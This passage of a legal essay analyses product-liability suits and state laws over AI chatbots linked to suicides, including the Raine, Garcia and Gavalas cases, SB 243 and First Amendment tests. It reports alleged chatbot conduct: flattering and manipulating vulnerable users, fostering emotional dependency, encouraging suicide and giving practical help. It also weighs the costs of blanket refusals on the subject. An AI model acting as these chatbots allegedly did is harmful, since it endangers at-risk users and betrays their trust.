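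The court in *McCollum* distinguished Osbourne from the radio station in *Weirum* partly because he had not urged particular listeners to act in real time, or interacted with them at all. A chatbot does interact with a particular listener in real time, so this distinction works against companies, even though *McCollum* is the decision they cite most often in suicide cases. *Weirum* still differs from a chatbot case because the station's staff planned the contest and chose the words, and the man who died was a bystander who had never heard the broadcast.

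*Rice v. Paladin*, the case over the manual for contract killers, helps the families less than its facts suggest. The publisher settled in 1999 before a trial, and the claim was for aiding murder, which required intent. *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a negligence case, is closer. An appeals court upheld damages against a magazine that had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement, which a man's business partner used to have him killed. The magazine was liable because the danger was obvious from the advertisement itself and because commercial advertising has weaker constitutional protection, though it had no duty to investigate its advertisers. The danger is also obvious from a conversation in which a user states a plan to die, but only software processes that conversation unless a person reads it.

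### Snap, Omegle and social media

In other cases, the plaintiffs sued over a feature. Snapchat once had a filter that printed a user's speed over a photo, and many young users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three of them died in Wisconsin when their car left the road after reaching 123 miles an hour. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the parents sue for negligent design because their claim did not depend on the content of anyone's messages.

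Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random for video chats, matched an 11-year-old girl with a man in his thirties who abused her online for years. In *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), a federal judge in Oregon let her design claims proceed because the company did not need to review or delete any messages to stop pairing children with adults. The site closed in 2023 after a settlement.

Both rulings concerned Section 230, not the First Amendment, but they suggest a different way of separating design from content than the Netflix case did. The Netflix judge asked where the harm came from, whereas the Omegle judge asked what the company would have to change. The girl's claim would have failed under the Netflix approach, because she would not have been harmed if the man had been kind to her.

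Judges in the social media litigation have taken a similar approach. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases, assessed the platforms' features one at a time. She allowed claims over missing parental controls and weak age checks, because a platform can fix those without changing what it publishes, and dismissed several others. In the parallel California state cases, the judge held that the platforms are not "products" but allowed a negligence claim to proceed, ruling that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred it.

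A jury in the state cases later found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. The firm cautions that courts may treat language models differently and that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule.

The verdict is encouraging for the families, but social media plaintiffs have an advantage because endless scrolling can keep a child from sleeping even if every video is harmless. A claim that a chatbot talked someone into suicide depends on what the chatbot said.

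### What Conway ruled about the app

In the same May 2025 order, Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product under product liability law so far as Garcia's claims "arise from defects" in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Character Technologies had argued that this law does not apply to services or intangible content, and that Character.AI, as software, is intangible (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). As Rinkerman explains, courts generally do not treat ideas, words or expressions as products, and Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed the game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing. But a Florida judge had treated the Lyft app as a product when a driver using it hit someone.

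She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning is too quick, because a harmful song also reaches listeners only because somebody manufactured the record, and this doesn't make the lyrics a manufacturing defect. The Lyft comparison doesn't help much either, since the passer-by was hurt by a car, not by something she read.

Daniel Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that a claim blaming the chatbot's words for a boy's death is "as content-based as liability can get", whatever its label. He compares it to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court protected people who picketed a soldier's funeral from a claim for emotional distress. That claim also relied on a general rule of tort law, but a court could not decide it without considering what the signs said. Lyons thinks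 Garcia's suit would have faced strict scrutiny and probably lost.

Conway's formula allows for this objection because it covers only claims about the app. She left the task of separating those claims from claims about the words to a later stage, which the case never reached. She also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger.

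### Six allegations from the Raine complaint

The Raines allege that both ChatGPT's features and its replies were dangerous, so their complaint is a good test of the distinction. Suppose ChatGPT had kept every feature they object to but had answered each of Adam's messages about death as a good crisis counsellor would. The middle column of the table shows the likely result under the Netflix approach, and the last column shows the likely result under the Omegle approach.

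| Allegation | Would a claim over the death remain if the words had been harmless? | Could OpenAI fix it without changing what ChatGPT may write? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier chats | No | Yes |
| Flattery | No | Hardly |
| No age check | No | Yes |
| No cut-off after detected risk | Possibly | Only in part |
| Encouraging replies | No | No |
| Practical help | No | No |

OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines allege that ChatGPT stored his values, tastes and beliefs and used them to write replies that would appeal to him. If the replies had been harmless, the same memory would have made ChatGPT a better tutor, and perhaps a better source of comfort. Memory could also have harmed his privacy, but that would be a separate legal claim. Still, OpenAI could turn memory off for teenagers without restricting the ideas ChatGPT can express.

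An age check similarly operates before the conversation starts, and it would not restrict an adult's conversation once the adult had passed it. But a claim based on a missing age check is weak on causation. The Raines want OpenAI to block minors who lack a parent's verified consent, but Adam began by using ChatGPT for geometry and Spanish, and many parents would have agreed to that.

Flattery is mostly a matter of content, though it resembles a design feature. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It could correct this by rewarding different replies in training, which looks like engineering. But a jury can't identify excessive agreement without comparing what the user wrote with what the chatbot answered, and a rule against agreeing too much is a rule about opinions. Volokh makes a related objection, telling Bloomberg Law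 that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". Unlike a chatbot, though, a novel does not adjust to what a reader has confided, and the Raines' case depends on that adjustment.

The missing cut-off is the only allegation that might stand even if all of ChatGPT's replies had been harmless, provided OpenAI had a duty to step in. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing followed. By contrast, they say, ChatGPT protects copyright by refusing requests for the full text of a book about OpenAI. But a cut-off would respond to what the user writes about and would end a conversation on that subject. The software also failed to detect the risk when it mattered most, scoring the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk.

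Claims that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or gave practical help with it target the words, because they would fail if the words had been harmless. To fix either problem, OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from writing certain things. A family can't turn these into design claims by describing training as a manufacturing process, since nearly everything a model writes comes from training.

The difficulty increases when the Raines have to name a safer design. They propose OpenAI's old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm, which restricts a subject. It would also have stopped ChatGPT from giving mild early replies like those the complaint quotes. If a court awards damages because OpenAI dropped the rule, other companies will adopt it, and their chatbots will also refuse people who want to talk about a dead friend.

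One allegation about testing is harder to classify as content. According to the Raines, documentation for a later model indicates that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that in those tests it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. In longer exchanges, its success rate fell to 73.5%. A jury would have to look at content to decide what counts as a failure. But OpenAI had already decided that ChatGPT should refuse these requests, so the jury would be holding the company to its own specification rather than choosing a rule for it. The allegation therefore fits the remark in *Winter* about software that does not do what its makers designed it to do.

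The Omegle approach seems better, because the Netflix approach would excuse almost any feature that caused harm through a conversation. In practice, however, a jury that hears ChatGPT's reply about what Adam owed his parents will find it hard to award damages for the memory setting alone. A judge could tell the jurors to treat the replies only as evidence of what the features did, and some might be able to follow that instruction.

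### A book, a stranger or a confidant

Companies fare better if a court compares a chatbot's output to a published book or to advice from a stranger. Tone makes both comparisons and argues that liability should mostly not reach output that would be protected in either form. For the comparison to a stranger, he relies on *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a Pennsylvania coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. The state's highest court held that the operator owed the visitor no duty, because an adult with all his faculties can decide for himself whether to listen.

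Tone's comparisons work well for most of what people ask chatbots. A user who asks how to mend a roof is like someone reading a manual, and a company that had to guarantee every answer would stop providing them. *Yania* is a poor fit for a 16-year-old, or for anyone whose messages show that he is not in full possession of his faculties. Unlike a stranger, a chatbot can also retain what a person said in January.

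The families reply that a chatbot adapts to one vulnerable person. Garcia (2025) told senators that chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". For example, in exchanges from his phone, her son Sewell wrote that he would keep living so that he could get back to the character, and the character asked him to promise to stay loyal to it. Rinkerman contrasts these exchanges with a library book, which could not have answered him.

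Tone accepts that a chatbot's guidance goes well beyond what a book offers, and that a psychiatrist owes patients a duty of care because of their relationship. The Raines try to use the second point in a claim under California's unfair competition law. They allege that OpenAI in effect practised psychology without a licence, because ChatGPT used open-ended questions and clinical empathy to change how Adam felt. The theory is ambitious, since a sympathetic friend asks open-ended questions too. A court might more easily say that a company owes users more care than a stranger would if it designs a product to act as a confidant and profits when they treat it as one.

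Tone's better argument is that a developer handling so many conversations a day can't keep track of what it would need to know about each user. He concedes that repeated warnings to a developer would strengthen a negligence claim, but he thinks they would not overcome the First Amendment objection to imposing the duty.

### When the final act is the user's own

Whether a defendant owed a duty of care is a legal question, so a judge can end a negligence case before a jury hears it. California judges consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and what burden a duty would place on the community. The judge in the Netflix case added that when the alleged harm is suicide, California courts require "a very high degree of foreseeability".

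*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) will probably be the main obstacle for the families in San Francisco. Kenneth Nally killed himself at 24 after receiving counselling from his pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI can argue that it likewise had no duty when its chatbot failed to alert anyone. But the pastors had tried to help, and the case concerned whether they had done too little. It offers much less protection to a company whose own system allegedly told a boy how to proceed.

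Judges traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions, for example when a defendant had custody of the person or had brought on an uncontrollable impulse. Many courts now add that a defendant cannot avoid liability by pointing to the event whose risk made its conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who fits a faulty lock cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Likewise, if a defendant must take care because suicidal users may kill themselves, a suicide is the expected result of carelessness and does not break the causal link.

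Under California law, the Raines must still prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Their complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. His earlier illness does not excuse OpenAI, because a defendant is responsible for harm it causes to someone who was already vulnerable, but it does make it harder to show that the chatbot changed the outcome. The Raines point to his use of ChatGPT, which grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March, but his worsening condition could explain both that increase and the rise in his self-harm messages.

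Causation is even harder to prove in a design claim, because the family has to connect the death to a particular feature rather than to the conversations as a whole. In a failure-to-warn claim, causation is easier to prove in one respect if the user was a child, because a parent can testify that she would have taken the phone away if she had been warned. That testimony isn't available for an adult user, because nobody would have received the warning on his behalf.

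### The cases now in court

Jonathan Gavalas of Florida died in October 2025 at age 36. His father sued Google in March 2026 for wrongful death and product liability, according to O'Brien (2026). He alleges that the Gemini chatbot drew his son into a series of delusions, including a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. In *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo (2026) report that, according to the suit, Gavalas repeatedly voiced doubts about dying and worried about his family, and Gemini told him to leave letters and videos. If the transcripts confirm this, his case resembles Michelle Carter's more closely than most of the others do.

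Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* adds that Gemini several times reminded Gavalas that it was an AI system in a role play and referred him to a crisis line, then returned to the story. Google cites the referrals in its defence, but they also support a design claim, because a guardrail does little if the scenario can resume immediately.

In May Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the allegations about design are really based on the chatbot's output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). It also said courts have rejected such product claims to avoid "difficult" First Amendment questions. Google has a point about the history, but avoiding those questions does not resolve them in its favour. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December.

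*Lyons v. OpenAI* arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Emily Lyons, who administers his estate, sued in federal court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's design had fed his delusions. A separate suit over his mother's death was already in state court, and OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the overlap. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal (2026)). The claims can proceed, as Courthouse News reported, but Seeborg ruled only on timing and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

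The two suits may separate questions that the other cases combine. Soelberg read the replies and acted on them, so OpenAI can argue that he was free to disregard them. It can't make that argument against the estate of his mother, whom he killed, because she wasn't the reader.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment*, Mak (2026) calls the suit a novel use of product liability law and traces the strategy to the states' cases against cigarette makers. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because a cigarette harms the smoker whatever is printed on the packet. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow, whether or not it succeeds. Uthmeier's office has also conducted a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Rinkerman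 (2026).

One of the newest suits begins with how a student got access to Gemini. The EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a 13-year-old who came across the chatbot, without looking for it, in the search engine on her school laptop. Within months she was exchanging thousands of messages with it. She is alive, and her lawyers filed the suit on 4 November. Google could have kept Gemini off school laptops without censoring anything, so her claim about access passes the Omegle test, but her allegation that Gemini helped her plan her suicide does not.

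In *Joshi v. OpenAI*, the Florida State University shooting case, Vandana Joshi alleges negligence, product defects, and negligent entrustment, which applies, for example, to someone who lends a car to a drunk person. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account and that ChatGPT had no proper way of passing a dangerous conversation to a human (Rinkerman). Both arguments concern access and supervision, although someone would have had to read the conversation to know it was dangerous. Other parts of her complaint, such as the claim that ChatGPT endorsed the gunman's delusions, are about what ChatGPT said.

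OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which Law360 covered in September, rests on foreseeability and duty. Joshi's reply, which Law360 covered in October, argues against the free-speech defence. The judge may not need to decide the free-speech question, because the negligence claims fail under Florida law if he finds that OpenAI owed her husband no duty.

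## Laws that limit what a chatbot may say and to whom

A judge may be able to end a family's lawsuit over one death without ruling on free speech. But a law restricting a chatbot's output applies to every user in advance, and the legislature has to describe the forbidden words in the statute. This makes it harder for a legislature than for a family to argue that its target is the product's design rather than speech. California passed the best-known of these laws in 2025, and other states followed quickly.

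### What California's SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Skadden, calls it the first comprehensive state law on companion chatbots.

The act applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The act exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or similar tasks, smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship, and video-game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

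Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Adam Raine used ChatGPT for geometry and later as a confidant, so the exemption for bots used only for productivity would not apply. OpenAI could argue that a general assistant isn't a companion in the ordinary sense.

An operator's central duty is to maintain a protocol to stop its chatbot from writing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". An operator without such a protocol must not let its chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. Whether a state may compel such referrals is a separate constitutional question.

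This is a duty to have a protocol, so one harmful reply doesn't by itself prove a violation. A company could say it had complied if its reasonable filter missed a message, but it would have a hard time arguing that it "maintains" a protocol if it published one and then switched the filter off.

The act doesn't define the content that the protocol must prevent. A clause on reporting refers to protocols that prohibit a response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that would rule out a sympathetic reply to someone who says he wants to die, and even the referral that the act requires. A judge would probably look for a narrower meaning, such as content that promotes or assists suicide.

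The duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and the act requires no age check. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Every operator must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

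From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The reports must exclude personal information, and the office publishes the data. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and games, and some supporters withdrew. The number of referrals is weak evidence of safety, since OpenAI cites more than 100 in Adam's case.

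Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The act leaves other legal duties in force, so complying with it is not a complete defense to a negligence claim. For deaths after it took effect, the act may also be a better basis for negligence per se than California's aiding-suicide statute, because a family would not have to prove that the company acted deliberately.

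The act took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly nine months after Adam died, according to Intelligibberish's *78 AI Chatbot Bills in 27 States* (2026). The same source also says the act bans romantic role-play with minors, but the act's text contains no such ban.

### The laws of 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had companion-chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. Many of these laws mainly require disclosures and referrals, while others also restrict what a chatbot may write to a minor.

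New York's law is the strictest described here. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it bars companies from offering users under 18 chatbot features such as pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 prohibited categories and adds that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

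The table adds laws from two law firms' surveys, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and from MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

| State | Main limits or duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York | No encouragement of self-harm or emotional dependency for under-18s; age checks | 1 January 2027 |
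| Oregon | No simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors; referrals that interrupt the conversation; private lawsuits | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors; protocols for suicidal thoughts and eating disorders | 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska and Idaho | General safety and transparency duties for conversational AI | 1 July 2027 |

Tennessee has also forbidden AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental-health professionals. This ban is narrower than the Raines' claim that ChatGPT in effect practised psychology, and easier to defend because states have long punished people who pose as doctors.

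California legislated on chatbots again in September 2026, when Newsom signed bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Xinhua reports that developers must also publish annual child-safety risk assessments and submit to independent audits, which the legislature had dropped from SB 243 the year before.

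*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a list of bills from the campaign group Public Citizen, records governors' vetoes in Arizona in 2026 and of California's AB 1064 in 2025. AB 1064 would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging suicide. Governor Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, because no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a particular kind of sentence.

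Federal proposals would also restrict chatbots. One is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks. It would also fine anyone up to $100,000 for making a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. A company's ignored test reports are more likely to prove recklessness than any other state of mind, so the bill would reach companies that incitement law and the aiding-suicide statutes miss.

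### Whether a law targets content

If the First Amendment doesn't cover a chatbot's output, a state needs only a rational basis for restricting it. If it does, the justification the state needs depends first on whether the law targets content.

A ban on encouraging suicide plainly targets content, and because the ban restricts only one viewpoint, *Chiles* makes it harder to defend. A two-hour limit on every conversation is content-neutral because it applies whatever the user is talking about, so it would probably face intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the state must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

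Exemptions can make a law content-based even if its main rule is neutral. Ohio required social media sites to get a parent's consent before opening an account for a child under 16. The law exempted sites where users could only comment on news from established outlets, and officials had to consider a site's subject matter when judging whether children were likely to use it. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), two of the three judges on a Sixth Circuit panel held that these provisions made the law content-based, so strict scrutiny applied.

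SB 243 has a similar weakness because its exemption for video-game characters depends partly on whether they can discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. A company could cite the Ohio ruling to argue that California chooses which chatbots to regulate based on the topics they discuss.

### Minors' rights and age checks

California's ban on selling violent video games applied only to buyers under 18. The state argued in *Brown* that it could restrict children's access to violent material just as it restricts their access to pornography. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court had let a state forbid the sale of sexual material to minors even though adults had a right to buy it. But the Court in *Brown* refused to extend that rule to violence. It held that minors have significant First Amendment rights and that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas" they encounter.

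California also failed in *Brown* to justify its law as a way to help parents. The Court doubted that a state may punish a seller for giving children protected speech because their parents might disapprove, and the games industry's age ratings already let parents decide. Under *Brown*, a chatbot's reply about suicide doesn't lose its protection merely because the user is 15.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) was more favourable to the states. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may keep them from it, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. He accepted that adults have a right to see it, but held that the law burdened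 them only incidentally because they have no right to avoid proving their age. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought a law that burdens adults because of what they want to read should face strict scrutiny.

*Paxton* supports requiring an age check before sexually explicit conversations with a chatbot. It gives much less support to requiring one for companion chatbots in general, because most of what they write is not obscene for minors. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental because minors had no right to the material, and that reasoning does not apply to replies that a 15-year-old has a right to read.

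### Three judges on Ohio's parental-consent law

The Ohio ruling of 18 June 2026 was a narrow victory for the state, and the three judges wrote separately. Judge Eric Clay concluded that the law survived strict scrutiny. Judge Alice Batchelder voted to uphold it without deciding whether it did, because NetChoice had challenged the whole law without showing how it applied to the full range of sites. She also doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented and would have held that the law failed strict scrutiny.

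Clay distinguished *Brown* because Ohio hadn't told sites what subjects children could read about. He thought a parent's involvement would itself reduce the harm of long, unsupervised use. He also found Ohio's evidence stronger than California's in *Brown*. The record included a federal health advisory that described a natural experiment in which Facebook opened to US colleges at different times. When the site reached a college, depression rose by 9% over the baseline and anxiety by 12%. But according to the same advisory, most of the research showed only correlation.

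A state would need similar evidence about chatbots. Logs like Adam Raine's prove that ChatGPT can produce dangerous replies, but they don't show how often chatbots harm users or whether those users would have been safer without them. Clay's distinction also fails for a ban on encouraging suicide, because such a ban restricts what a minor may read. He warned that a parental-consent rule would be different if a state used it to impose "a value judgment about subject matter".

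The ruling may matter more for who can bring a challenge. Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice couldn't assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay thought companies that profit from holding children's attention were poor representatives of the children this might harm. Ritz relied on *Craig v. Boren*, in which a beer vendor could assert the rights of young men even though she profited from their drinking. Conway had used the same case to let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. If other courts follow Clay, a chatbot company challenging a law for minors would have to rely on its own speech rights, and its claim that harmful replies are its own speech is weak.

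In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) calls the result an unusual setback for NetChoice. Ritz cited Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that a similar Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional but agreed to leave it in force while the case continued. Clay's view that Ohio met strict scrutiny is therefore one judge's opinion, and other courts have good reason to hesitate before adopting it.

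### A ban on all output about suicide

Suppose a state banned chatbots from producing any output about suicide. The state's interest in preventing deaths is compelling, but the ban is very poorly tailored to it. It would stop a chatbot from explaining warning signs to a worried mother, or from playing a distressed caller so that a crisis-line volunteer can practise. A student could not get help with an essay on the suicide in *Anna Karenina*. Campaigners on both sides of an assisted-dying bill could not use a chatbot to draft their arguments, though newspapers could still legally print the same arguments.

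The rule also leaves out books, films and search engines, which could still provide the same information about suicide. A similar omission counted against California in *Brown*. And the rule might hurt the people it is meant to protect, since users who confide in a chatbot would get a refusal.

A rule barring chatbots from discussing suicide would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, because a state has several less restrictive options. It could forbid only encouragement or practical instructions, or require stronger safeguards once a user shows signs of risk. Limiting the rule to minors would not change that, because minors also have a right to read and discuss novels that depict suicide, such as *Anna Karenina*. SB 243's reporting clause would have much the same problem if a court read it literally.

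### A ban on encouraging or helping a user at risk

A narrower rule might read: "A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from urging suicide on a user who has shown signs of being suicidal, or giving him practical help with it." This rule serves the same interest but fits it much more closely, because it does not restrict general discussion and applies when the words are most dangerous.

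The ban on practical help has direct support in *Melchert-Dinkel*, where the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a ban on assisting suicide but struck down the ban on encouraging it. In the ban on urging suicide, "urging" should mean pressing someone to go through with it, so that a chatbot could still lawfully tell a person that his despair is understandable. This ban would have to satisfy strict scrutiny because it restricts a viewpoint, but with that definition it would restrict little speech of public value.

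Such a law would still block some lawful speech. A novelist who writes in the voice of a suicidal narrator may look like a person at risk, and the chatbot might refuse to finish her scene. It might also refuse to answer a terminally ill man in California who asks about an assisted death that the state allows. The legislature could exempt conversations like his, as the aiding-suicide statute already exempts people who comply with the assisted-dying law. An exemption for fiction is riskier, since a suicidal user can claim to be writing a story. A better rule might let the chatbot continue the novel while withholding details that someone could use in real life.

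The words "reasonable measures" matter because a company can't check every reply. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. Under that rule, a seller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Similarly, fining a company for every bad reply, whatever it had done to prevent them, would push companies to block the whole subject. But companies may not know what "reasonable" requires. Clay noted that courts relax the vagueness test somewhat when a law imposes only civil penalties.

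The obvious alternatives restrict less speech but may not be enough. A crisis referral doesn't undo a harmful reply that follows it, and parental controls would not have protected Zane Shamblin, who was an adult of 23. Of the three model rules, this one has the best chance of surviving a court challenge if the state can prove two things. It must show that chatbots do urge suicidal users to kill themselves or help them do it, and that filters can reduce this without blocking most other conversations.

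### An age limit on companion chatbots

The third model rule is "No company may offer a companion chatbot to anyone under 18." The state's interest is children's psychological welfare, which courts also regard as compelling. A state could argue that intermediate scrutiny is enough because the rule targets a kind of relationship, whatever the chatbot and the child discuss. Companies would reply that the rule depends on content because a companion is defined by the emotional character of what it writes. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome would probably depend on how exactly the law defines a companion chatbot.

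An age limit would have kept Sewell Setzer off Character.AI if the age check had worked, but whether it would have helped Adam Raine depends on whether the law's definition of a chatbot covered ChatGPT. If it did, a 17-year-old would also lose a tutor because it remembers her and answers warmly. Children would lose the chance to write fiction as well as read it, since they write half of every scene they play with a character. A shy teenager would lose a way to practise conversation with an invented friend, which is valuable even if it isn't political speech.

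The age limit is in one respect harsher than the law in *Brown*, which still let parents buy a violent game for their child. Less restrictive alternatives include requiring parental consent, as in Ohio, and removing particular features while letting minors use the rest, as in New York. But a chatbot that may not build emotional dependency is hardly a companion, so New York's approach may come close to an age limit in practice. California's session limits restrict less and don't depend on what anyone writes, though a short session can still contain a dangerous reply.

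Age checks burden adults too, because someone who wants to discuss suicidal thoughts may be unwilling to identify himself first. New York reduces that burden by requiring an age-check method that doesn't use government identification, and by requiring deletion of the data. A total ban for minors seems likely to fail under strict scrutiny but could well survive intermediate scrutiny.

### xAI's challenge in Minnesota

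Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures is the closest current test of whether a state may forbid a kind of output. MPR News explains that the law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part absent from the original photo. Legislators passed it 197 to 1 (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). A company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, and the people in the images can sue (MPR News, 2026).

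xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban" (CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*) and objects that its definition of an intimate part includes body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune reported. The company says it already forbids such images without consent, but that the law would also restrict its users' lawful expression. The US Justice Department filed in its support, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

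In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Minnesota described its target as "the tools that allow these terrible images to proliferate". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office had argued in an earlier filing that a company challenging an entire law must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its lawful ones. The same argument had helped Ohio win in June. A ban on fake nudes of real people made without their consent has many applications that seem lawful.

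Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", but called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to Reuters reporter Mike Scarcella. The federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No ruling on whether the ban violates the First Amendment had emerged by early December.

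A final ruling for Minnesota would give other states only limited help. The person in a fake nude is a third party who never used the tool, and the law has long protected people's privacy and reputation from others' speech. But a chatbot that encourages suicide harms the listener. The Minnesota law also exempts images that require technical or artistic skill. This protects painters and skilled editors, but it lets xAI argue that the state permits the same harmful image if someone puts more work into making it.

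A ruling for xAI could do more damage to chatbot laws. If a state can't forbid an output that identifies and humiliates a real person, it will struggle to forbid one that merely expresses approval of a user's plan. To defend a ban on urging a suicidal user to act, the state could still cite its interest in preserving life, which is one of the strongest interests a state can have.

### Product safety or censorship of adults

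Supporters regard these laws as ordinary product safety rules. A state can require child-resistant caps on medicine bottles before any child is poisoned, and without proving that the manufacturer meant harm. A company already decides what its chatbot refuses and how long a conversation can last. On this view, SB 243 only requires the company to take those decisions seriously, and no adult loses access to an idea, because the same information is still available in books and from other people.

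The comparison with medicine caps works well for audits, session limits and tests before release. A state can require a company to measure how well its safeguards keep working in long conversations without dictating which opinions the chatbot may express, although requiring the company to publish the results raises separate questions. The comparison works badly for a ban on output, because the danger of a reply about suicide comes from its meaning.

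Opponents argue that rules for vulnerable users become rules for everyone. Nobody can reliably tell a suicidal adult from a novelist, or a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old who won't show identification, so a cautious company will give all of them the most restricted version. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), where the state had banned selling anyone books that might corrupt minors. The Court said this was "to burn the house to roast the pig" and unanimously struck the law down.

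Large penalties make that fear more credible. A penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, as in Minnesota, gives a company reason to withdraw a whole feature, including its lawful uses.

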